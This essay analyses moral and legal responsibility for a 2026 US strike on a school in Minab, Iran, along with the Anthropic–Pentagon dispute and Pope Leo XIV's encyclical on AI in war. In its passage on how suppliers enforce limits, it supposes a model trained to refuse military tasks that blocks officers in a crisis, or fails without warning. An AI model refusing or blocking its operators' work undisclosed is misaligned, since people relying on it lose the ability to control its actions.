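The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators thought the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". They relied on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and expert advice. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

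The mission's central claim is that American forces acted recklessly because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. A reckless person notices a danger and goes ahead, while a negligent person fails to notice a danger he should have noticed. The Pentagon officials who spoke to Bloomberg described something closer to negligence, since confidence in the military label remained high. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* also reports the mission's statement that the Americans relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which Bloomberg's sources do not mention. If the statement is true, someone had a recent reason to attack the building, and old data alone does not explain the strike.

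Lawyers have not settled the question either. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that whether a targeting error amounts to a war crime depends heavily on the circumstances, and stresses that this site plainly looked like a school. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. On 18 November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) took up American accountability under the law of war in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

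The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. But Cooper had acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The White House dismissed the UN report and said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

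In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, while officials familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for several months. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the cause remained officially unexplained.

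### Aquinas on accidental killing

Trump's remark that nobody attacked the school on purpose may well be true, but it does not settle the moral question. In his article on killing by chance, Aquinas agrees that chance events are not sins in themselves, because every sin is voluntary, but he argues that a death nobody wanted can be indirectly voluntary. A man who ought to remove a cause of death and leaves it in place is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". This can happen when he does something unlawful, or does something lawful without enough care.

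If the war had no just cause, as Cardinal McElroy held, the first of these reasons counts against the leaders who chose it. The second reason holds even if the war was just. For years the database contained a false record that could get people killed, and several people had the job of correcting such records.

As with the men whom Lavender wrongly marked, double effect cannot justify the strike, because the officers meant to destroy the building. Their only possible excuse is that they took due care and still did not know it was a school. Amnesty applies almost the same test when it says that the American authorities "could, and should, have known" this.

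Aquinas does not say how much care is due, but it is reasonable to ask for more when the possible harm is grave and the check is easy. The school was a fixed building, visible in commercial satellite images. At half an hour per site, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites against recent images in one ten-hour day.

The staff also had reason to doubt the database, even if they had no particular reason to doubt the Minab entry. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that government auditors had criticised the system in 2020. Even a low error rate makes mistakes likely in a long list. Suppose that errors are independent. If one entry in 200 is wrong, a list of 1,000 targets has about five mistakes on average, and the chance that it has none is under 1 per cent. If only one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is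 still about 63 per cent.

This may explain how the UN mission could describe the strike as reckless even though reviewers felt confident about the site. A planner can be sure of each target and still know that a list of that length, from that database, almost certainly includes some civilian buildings. But that knowledge alone does not prove recklessness, because every large air campaign carries some risk of error, and a rule that forbade all such risk would forbid all such campaigns. The planners should be judged on whether they took the easy precautions that would have reduced the risk.

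A defender of the operation would answer that speed was a precaution. Hitting Iran's forces before they could fire may have saved American sailors and people in neighbouring countries. That is a good reason to attack missile launchers and radars in the first hours, but a weaker reason to include a building whose record nobody had recently confirmed. Planners could have postponed strikes on such sites to the second or third day, or carried them out at night. An army sure that it had found a barracks might still prefer to attack by day, so the timing counts against the planners only if they had reason to doubt the record.

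### Experiments on deferring to machines

Whether the staff's reliance on Maven was blameworthy depends partly on whether their superiors could have predicted it. Experiments suggest that they could.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with more than 500 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in about 58 per cent of cases in the first study and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

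The participants were ordinary volunteers who had a fading memory of an image and no file to consult. Following advice made more sense for them than for Centcom staff, who could have called up a new photograph. The study therefore shows how readily people defer when they are unsure, whereas the officers in the Minab case reportedly felt sure.

A 2025 experiment by Salatino and colleagues comes closer to the military setting. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They did this without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted toward the AI's advice. They also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. Feeling less responsible may lead a person to check less, though it does not reduce his actual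 responsibility.

Experience with AI may not remove the problem. In a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with almost no knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives thousands of staff a short course on a new system may be teaching many of them just enough to rely on it too much.

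In all these studies the machine gives a bad answer, but at Minab part of the trouble seems to have been that Maven gave no warning and staff took this as reassurance. A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick fits that case better. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students who had it noticed 59 per cent of the problems. Students without a computer noticed 97 per cent of the same problems, because they had kept watching the gauges.

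### Who could have known?

Augustine is the usual authority for excusing soldiers who follow orders. In *Against Faustus* (book XXII, chapter 75) he considers a righteous man who serves under an ungodly king. If it is unclear whether an order to fight is wrong, the king may be guilty while "the soldier is innocent, because his position makes obedience a duty". This clearly covers a crew who launch a Tomahawk from a ship, because they receive coordinates, cannot see the building and have no practical way to question the target's label.

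Ignorance excuses fewer people further up the chain of command. Vitoria gave counsellors a heavier duty of inquiry than ordinary soldiers, who cannot find out a ruler's reasons. He also denied that obedience excuses everything, arguing that if ignorance were always enough, it would excuse the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders. He was writing about the justice of a whole war, not about single targets, but his reasoning carries over to targets, so the more a person can find out and prevent, the more he has to examine.

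The top political leaders could not have known about one building in Minab, but they knew, or could easily have asked, how the demand for speed would affect the checks. On the evidence so far, Hegseth's position is worse than Trump's, because he also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, made this connection in a resolution to impeach him. In Hegseth's defence, a civilian-harm review was routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it would have exposed the mistake. That uncertainty weakens the claim that his cuts caused these deaths, but it does not show that he took due care, because removing a safeguard is careless even if nobody can prove that it would have worked.

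Cooper, as head of Centcom, had the clearest duty to verify. American doctrine requires commanders to decide which targets to strike and to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Orenstein's analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), reprinted by Iran Chamber Society, says that Centcom officers reportedly created the strike's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking that it was current. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

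The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable, but nobody has established publicly whether Centcom used it. If Cooper's staff skipped it, his ignorance looks culpable. If they did it and received a false assurance, the people who gave that assurance bear more of the blame.

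Unlike Lamech, the analyst who wrote the note in 2019 looked and recorded what he saw. He could also have telephoned the database's managers or checked a year later that the entry had changed. How much he is to blame for not doing so depends on whether he knew the two systems were not connected. The managers did know, or should have known, because connecting such systems was their job. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the old database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entry, and its replacement, which is years late.

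The officers who approved the target are the hardest case. Each saw a record that earlier colleagues had accepted, and could reasonably think that somebody else had checked it. But repeated approval adds little assurance if everyone reads the same file. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a wrong label. The mistake gets past all five about three times in 100 if they work from separate evidence, but half the time if they all depend on the same record and would all miss the same clue. An officer in that position can at least ask how old the picture is. If he had the time and standing to ask and did not, he shares the blame. If he had only a minute per target, most of his share passes to whoever set the schedule.

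Palantir's duty is narrower. A supplier should tell customers plainly what its product does not check, but it does not have to know what stands on every plot of land in Iran. Former senior officers with high-level clearances work for the company at Centcom's headquarters, so it had people well placed to notice that staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Whether they noticed is unknown. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible, but it does not prove earlier negligence. American courts do not admit later repairs as proof of fault, partly to avoid discouraging them.

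### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, it is unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the act, or the commander, who did not choose it, and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be answerable for each death.

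The argument fits Minab badly. Maven only supported decisions, and no public evidence suggests that it did anything its users could not have foreseen. People supplied the false label, and people approved the strike. Even if Maven ranked the site highly for reasons that nobody can now reconstruct, an officer still had to accept the ranking, and a commander had already chosen to use a system whose rankings he could not explain.

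The stronger reply to Sparrow is that responsibility can be shared without being lost. Christian moral theology has long held this. When Aquinas asks who must repay the victim of a theft (II-II, question 62, article 7), he includes people who never touched the goods: those who commanded it, advised it, consented to it, kept silent, or failed to prevent it. The duty to repay falls first on the person who gave the command, then on the one who carried it out. Someone who failed to prevent the theft is bound only if he was able and obliged to stop it. A similar ranking for Minab would put commanders who could verify the target well above an analyst whose note went unread.

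In practice, though, sharing blame can mean that nobody is held responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, an Air Force general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Neither case involved an unpredictable machine. The outcomes differed because only the CIA was willing to assign blame to individuals.

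AI could make such unwillingness easier to defend, because an investigator without access to the system cannot test the excuse that "the system did not flag it". The remedy is to keep records of who entered a target, how old the evidence was, what the software recommended and how long each reviewer spent on the target. These records would also protect officers who had objected.

The records are of little use if nobody outside the armed forces can see them. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline does not start as long as officials can describe the inquiry as unfinished.

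## The Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon: what makers of AI answer for

On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Palantir's main duty at Minab was to tell its customer what its product did not check. Anthropic claimed a larger role for suppliers, who would decide in advance which military uses of their products to forbid.

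### The two refusals and the lawsuits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two exclusions.

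Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its position on weapons by telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei answered publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

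Trump then issued his order, writing that he would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The company sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The courts have reached opposite results.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism, and that nothing in the record gave reason to think it would sabotage its own model. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who may manipulate a product. The majority had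 no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

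### The theologians' argument, premise by premise

Fourteen Catholic scholars backed Anthropic in a brief that OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* dates to 13 March. They sent a copy to the appeals court three days later. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, was one of the four main authors. The case that Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) make against autonomous weapons has five steps:

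1. Force in war is permissible only if someone has judged that it is proportionate to a legitimate military goal.
2. Someone must also have judged that the attack respects the immunity of civilians.
3. Both must be particular judgements by a human being. They call for prudence, which the theologians contrast with "mere pattern matching".
4. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight, so no human being makes these judgements.
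5. Therefore no use of such a weapon can satisfy *jus in bello*.

The first two premises are the just war rules of proportionality and discrimination, and the third depends on the tradition's account of prudence. The theologians add that autonomous weapons obscure human agency, shift responsibility from people to machines, and speed up decisions until people may have no part in them. They give these reasons less authority than the just war argument. Their case against mass surveillance rests on privacy, human dignity and subsidiarity (the principle that the smallest competent body should handle a matter), and does not use just war teaching.

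Most of the difficulty is in the third and fourth premises, because the theologians do not explain how specific a judgement has to be. Suppose a naval officer releases a weapon that will attack any warship it finds in a small, empty stretch of sea during the next 20 minutes. He has judged the danger to civilians for that place and time, but not for each ship. If that is enough, the fourth premise is false for some autonomous weapons, including the ones Chapa thought easiest to justify. If it is not enough, shelling a wood full of enemy troops may also be wrong, since the gunners do not judge each man. The theologians could reply that a gunner chose where the shell would land, whereas nobody chose which ship to attack. This reply is much stronger in a city, where a street can fill with civilians in 20 minutes.

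At a talk that John Grondelski described in New Oxford Review's *‘Target’ or Man?*, the political scientist Maryann Cusimano Love raised the related question of whether a commander who can only abort a strike has taken part in deciding it. On the theologians' premises, he could have done so only if he had the time and information to judge the strike and let it go ahead because of that judgment, rather than because he failed to press a button in time.

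The theologians also go further than Anthropic, because they would oppose an autonomous weapon even if it were perfectly reliable. Amodei's objection is that present systems are not reliable enough, so Anthropic could drop it if the technology improves.

### Protestant arguments about persons

Andrew Walker, an ethicist at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, reached a similar conclusion from Scripture in *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (National Review, 2026). He quotes Genesis 9:6, "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed", and takes it to mean that when killing is tragically necessary, human beings must do it and answer for it. He argues that an enemy soldier is also a responsible person, and that an army treats him as data when it lets an algorithm decide whether to kill him. Walker accepts AI "assistance" in identifying targets but rejects AI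 "authorization", which means approving the use of force.

Genesis 9:6 gives little support for holding AI's makers accountable, since it deals with the punishment of murderers. In the verse before it, God says he will require a reckoning even from animals. Under a more relevant law in Exodus 21, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death is liable only if he had been warned that it gored people and failed to keep it in. An ox cannot bear guilt in the way a person can, so the law bases liability on whether the owner knew of the danger. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its model makes lethal mistakes and sells it for lethal use cannot blame the model. Pope Leo's encyclical similarly demands that designers be accountable.

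O'Donovan's view that war extends the judgement courts exercise also supports Walker. If a strike resembles a court's sentence, there has to be a judge whom others can question about it.

But these arguments show only that a person must answer for each killing, not that a person must decide each one. A government could name an officer in advance to take the blame for everything an autonomous weapon does, as an owner does for a dangerous ox. To rule that out, Walker needs something like the Catholic theologians' third premise, that a killing is just only if somebody has judged it.

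### Formal and material cooperation

The theologians' brief is mainly about weapons and surveillance. It does not use the doctrine of cooperation in wrongdoing, which concerns people who help someone else do wrong. Catholic moralists usually apply this doctrine to suppliers. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century moral theologian, gave its main distinction a standard form.

Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing his intention, and it is always wrong. A locksmith cooperates formally if he opens a house for burglars because he wants part of the loot. Material cooperation means helping without sharing the intention, as when a locksmith sells tools to a customer who uses them for a burglary. It can be permissible if the helper's act is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason for it.

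The graver the wrong and the closer the help is to it, the stronger the reason for helping must be. A taxi driver who knowingly takes burglars to a house gives proximate help, and the garage that serviced his taxi gives remote help. Moralists also ask whether the wrong would have happened without the help. Most hold that helping with the wrongful act itself, such as by carrying the stolen goods out of the house, is no more excusable than formal cooperation, whatever the helper wanted.

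In his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*, Pope John Paul II wrote that nobody can justify formal cooperation by pointing out that civil law permits or requires it. He was writing about abortion and euthanasia, but the principle is general. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes therefore settles some of a supplier's moral questions, but not all of them.

The doctrine applies only where somebody does wrong. A company that helps an army find missile launchers in a just war is cooperating in something good. It may be cooperating in wrongdoing if a particular strike is wrongful, or if the whole war is, as Cardinal McElroy judged the Iran war to be.

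Claude reportedly ranked targets in that war as part of Maven. No evidence suggests that Anthropic wanted any civilian to die, so its cooperation in a wrongful strike would be material. It is harder to say how close that cooperation would be to the killing, because Anthropic is involved in both the training and the ranking when it supplies the model. Training a general-purpose model months earlier is remote from any killing, much like making steel for a tank, but ranking a particular building for attack is proximate when only an officer's approval is still needed.

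According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to Claude and cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment. It cannot weigh each strike, so it has to consider the likely pattern of use before it sells. It may be blameless for not knowing about a single strike, but not for being unaware of a pattern that newspapers have reported. Anthropic may still have a proportionate reason to sell, because good analysis can protect a country and spare civilians. It could also argue that the Pentagon would buy elsewhere, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. That would mean Anthropic's own sale does less harm, but every vendor can make the same argument.

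### Is the line between sorting and firing stable?

The doctrine gives Anthropic's line some support. When Claude only sorts intelligence, an officer decides whether to attack. He can refuse, and he has a duty to check, which the supplier may normally presume he will fulfill. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody has that role, so a mistake by the model can kill someone directly.

How much it matters that an officer, rather than an autonomous weapon, approves each strike depends on how well the officer checks the targets. Suppose a model wrongly marks 50 of 1,000 targets. If officers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, 10 wrongful strikes remain, but if they catch 10 per cent, 45 remain, nearly as many as an autonomous weapon would carry out. The 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described in Gaza are probably closer to the 10 per cent case. Amodei's reason for refusing to allow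 autonomous weapons, that the model is unreliable, is also a reason not to sell a tool for ranking targets to a headquarters that barely checks them.

A more stable rule would make the sale depend on how long an officer has to check each target, how recent his evidence is, and whether he can refuse without penalty. Neither of Anthropic's two limits sets such a condition, and the company could not have detected a breach. The rule would also be much more intrusive than a ban on autonomous weapons, because it would give a supplier a say in how a headquarters works.

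Jeffrey Bishop told Camosy that he could not be certain Anthropic would stand by its decision, and that AI companies have many reasons to build autonomous weapons, "not least the profit motive". A company that refuses because the technology is unreliable should say what evidence would change its mind. The theologians point to Waymo, which expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. A weapons maker would need a comparable safety target for civilian deaths, and would need to test its weapons against that target in the places where the army fights.

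### The case for public authority

Aquinas and the Catechism both leave decisions on war to those who hold public office. Paragraph 2310 of the Catechism also says these officials have the right to impose on citizens the obligations necessary for national defence. A company holds no public office, so if it can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, it has taken part of the ruler's authority without being appointed.

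Officials also answer for what they do. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can try officers, but the public cannot vote out a company's chief executive. In a post that appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon. Officials usually know more, too. Vitoria let ordinary subjects trust their superiors for that reason, and a software company is not much better informed than ordinary subjects are.

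The moral limits a supplier sets can also lead to deaths. If dozens of missiles approach a ship at once, waiting for a person to approve each defensive shot may lead to the loss of the ship and everyone aboard. A company with worse motives could use the same power to forbid the use of its software to defend an ally because it has factories in the country attacking that ally. An army with 50 suppliers could also have to follow 50 different sets of rules.

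Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, alleged in March that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations. Amodei has said that the company's exceptions concern broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

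The Pentagon's objection is sound for those calls. Officers who know about a fixed limit in advance can plan around it and use another tool, so the decision remains theirs. An offer to consider exceptions during an attack would let a company executive decide whether an operation goes ahead, even though it sounds more generous than a fixed limit.

### What a supplier may refuse

A government's authority to wage war does not entitle it to everyone's help with every means. Luther, like Vitoria, limited the duty to obey. In *Temporal Authority* (1523) he wrote that subjects must not follow a prince they know to be in the wrong, though they may obey if they cannot find out whether he is. Under paragraph 2311 of the Catechism, governments should make fair provision for people who refuse to bear arms, and those people should serve the community in another way. If someone under a ruler's direct command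 may refuse, a company negotiating a sale has at least as much freedom to do so.

Joel Thayer, a critic of Anthropic at the America First Policy Institute, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Monsignor Stuart Swetland, a canon lawyer and former naval officer, said in an OSV News article carried by Angelus News that suppliers have every right to put limits in their contracts, and that a government that dislikes the limits does not have to buy from them.

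But the comparison with a soldier is loose, because a company contains many people with different consciences and has a commercial interest in its reputation. In the same article, the business professor Anthony Cannizzaro relied on subsidiarity instead. He argued that a company may build its own values into a product without the state dictating them, but that the state can sometimes tell companies what to do. The clearest case is an emergency. If a country were under attack and only one company could keep its air defences working, refusing would abandon the innocent, and the state could rightly compel the company to help. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors makes it hard to claim that the Pentagon faced such an emergency.

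How a supplier enforces its refusal also matters. Lin found that Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon were only contractual, so the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might train in restrictions on functions the military needed. A contract leaves an officer able to break the limit in a crisis and answer for it later, while a trained refusal may stop him. If the supplier hid that refusal, soldiers relying on the tool could die when it failed without warning.

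Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, describing Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an apparent reprint of an ABC News report. Morally, a supplier that refuses some uses should disclose those refusals before the sale, let the buyer test for them, and give the buyer time to find a replacement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

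Legitimate authority lets a government choose widely among suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another one. That authority does not by itself justify penalizing a supplier that refuses. Hegseth's announcement barred contractors from non-military dealings with Anthropic, and Lin found that the statute gave him no power to do this. The appeals court rejected the company's claim of retaliation in the case before it, so the judges disagree about the motive. If Lin is right about the motive, the government also made it riskier for others to give the frank advice that Vitoria wanted rulers to hear before they fight.

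## Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical and the dispute over just war theory

The fourteen Catholic scholars who backed Anthropic in March 2026 based their case against autonomous weapons on just war theory. Two months later, Pope Leo XIV called that theory "outdated" in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, where he also forbids people to hand lethal decisions to machines. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. Catholics are expected to give it serious respect, though Leo does not claim that this one is infallible. If he has withdrawn the theory, Catholics need some other way to judge a war or a strike, but if he has only narrowed it, the old tests still apply and governments have less freedom to interpret them loosely.

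### "Outdated" in paragraph 192

Leo discusses just war theory at the end of a passage about propaganda, fading memories of the world wars, and algorithms that reward conflict. He wants "to reaffirm" that the theory is outdated, and complains that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so a country under attack may still fight. He thinks dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness are far more effective tools for resolving conflicts.

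Leo does not explain "the strictest sense" there. The phrase surely covers a country that fires on invading troops, but it is less clear whether it covers a country that sends soldiers to help an invaded neighbour, or one that fights on to recover a province it lost ten years ago. In 1993 the American bishops counted a massive assault on a population's basic rights as a just cause, which could justify using force to stop a genocide abroad. Leo neither repeats nor rejects that cause.

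Leo's word "reaffirm" implies an earlier statement, and footnote 182 cites one source for it, paragraph 258 of Pope Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020). In the lines Leo quotes, Francis observed that every war of recent decades had claimed a justification. Francis noted that the Catechism allows defence by military force under rigorous conditions, but that people easily read this right too broadly and end up defending even "preventive" attacks. He was criticising misuse of the right, and he assumed that the Catechism's conditions hold.

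Elsewhere in the same paragraph, Francis argued that because of modern weapons the risks of war will probably always exceed its supposed benefits, so he found it "very difficult nowadays to invoke the rational criteria elaborated in earlier centuries". In a note he added that Augustine had forged a concept of just war that "we no longer uphold". Leo's footnote omits these stronger remarks. In 2022, Francis told an Argentine news agency that it was time to rethink the concept of just war, according to National Catholic Reporter's *U.S. cardinal*.

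Leo may also have had Pius XII in mind. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update ‘just war’ theory* (2026) places Leo's sentence in line with long-standing papal concerns. In his 1944 Christmas message, Pius called the theory of war as a suitable way to settle international disputes out of date. He rejected war as an instrument of policy but still believed that states could defend themselves. In a 1965 passage quoted by National Catholic Register, the Second Vatican Council similarly distinguished defending one's people from trying to subjugate other nations. If Leo meant no more than this, his sentence does not challenge the case for defensive war.

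Francis and Leo both rely on the theory's own tests. Francis's claim about risks and benefits is a general judgment about proportionality, and Leo's claim that diplomacy works better is a general judgment about last resort. If they are right, hardly any war passes the tests. But a general judgment can be wrong about a particular war, and the only way to find out is to apply the tests to that war.

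### Three criteria for AI in war

Paragraphs 197 to 200 deal with weapons. Leo starts from an earlier Vatican document, which observed that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and so undermine the rule that force is a last resort. A government that puts few of its own soldiers at risk pays less for a war and may choose one sooner. He then forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and sets three criteria for using AI in war at all:

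- **Responsibility.** Investigators must be able to identify and check the whole chain of people behind a strike, including those who designed, trained, authorised and used the system.
- **Time for judgement.** Speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision.
- **Protection of civilians.** Those who select targets must not confuse civilians with combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless people.

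He draws three requirements from these. Military systems must allow people to reconstruct how a decision came about. Human control over lethal force must be "effective, self-aware and responsible". Governments must agree on a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

The criterion about time is the most original, because none of the traditional lists contains it. It has a root in Aquinas's account of prudence, where he repeats Aristotle's advice to deliberate slowly and then act quickly. On this reading, a 20-second review of a name on a list fails the criterion, but a sailor need not deliberate while missiles approach. His commanders can deliberate months earlier, when they decide what the ship's defences may shoot at.

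Read literally, Leo's ban on automating irreversible decisions forbids automatic air defence, because destroying an incoming missile is irreversible. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 183, where he accepts that AI can improve the protection of civilians. Religion News Service's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* suggests that he may have been thinking of the Ukrainian drones that bring down Russian ones. He also writes in paragraph 198 that AI "can only" make conflict faster and more impersonal, which contradicts paragraph 183. The most sensible reading is that his prohibition concerns decisions to kill people.

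In another respect, Leo's rule is wider than the one Anthropic defended, because it excludes "opaque" processes as well as automated ones. An officer who approves a strike on a program's recommendation, without being able to learn the reasons for it, would break the rule even though he gave the order himself. Leo also warns researchers in paragraph 209 that if they look only at their own field, they may unknowingly cooperate with projects that feed violence. He asks engineers to instil values in AI systems as far as possible and to let models set appropriate boundaries, which gives some support to a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

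### The older tests in the encyclical

Most of the traditional tests appear somewhere in the chapter on war, but several do not.

| Older test | In the encyclical's chapter on war |
|---|---|
| Just cause | Self-defence "in the strictest sense" (192) |
| Last resort | A principle that autonomous weapons violate (197) |
| Legitimate authority | No rule on who may decide to go to war |
| Comparative justice | Absent |
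| Right intention | No general rule, but criticism of wars for territory (190) and wars that distract from trouble at home (208) |
| Prospect of success | Absent |
| Proportionality of the war | In footnote 182, through the Catechism, and in paragraph 203 |
| Discrimination | The third criterion (199) |
| Proportionality of each attack | Partly, in the duty to consider the effect on defenceless people (199) |
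| Least harmful means | Absent |

The three criteria cannot replace just war theory, because they concern how people use AI and don't test whether a war is just. Suppose a state invades its neighbour to seize a port. Its officers record every decision, spend an hour on each target and carefully avoid harming civilians. They would satisfy all three criteria, but the invasion would still be a crime. To condemn it, Leo needs the rule about self-defence, which is a test of just cause.

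In paragraph 203, Leo regrets that people now treat proportionality in responding to aggression as a naive relic, so he probably doesn't consider every part of just war theory obsolete.

### Replaced, narrowed or protected from abuse

Commentators have drawn three different conclusions from the sentence in paragraph 192. Aleteia's *The Pope says just war theory is over* (2026) argues that the theory is finished and that AI destroys the theory's calculations rather than refining them. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo XIV says just war theory outdated. Catholics should take heed* also sides with the pope, but allows that the tradition's questions were never foolish. Eli McCarthy, quoted in The Week's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?*, wants to move on from the theory because he thinks it fails to train peacemakers and makes wars more likely to continue.

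A second group thinks Leo is tightening the theory. Fernández's address to the cardinals, in which he demands strict and proven necessity, fits this view. So does the position of Cardinal Joseph Tobin of Newark, who in *War and Peace* calls the doctrine a helpful tool that the Church may need to examine and possibly update.

Others hold that Leo objects only to the misuse of just war theory. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* lists the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser among those who notice that he applies just war criteria to new technology himself. Footnote 182 favours this reading, since the lines Leo chose from Francis are about people who stretch the Catechism's conditions. But the word "outdated" in the main sentence favours the first reading, since it is an odd way to describe a sound theory that people misuse.

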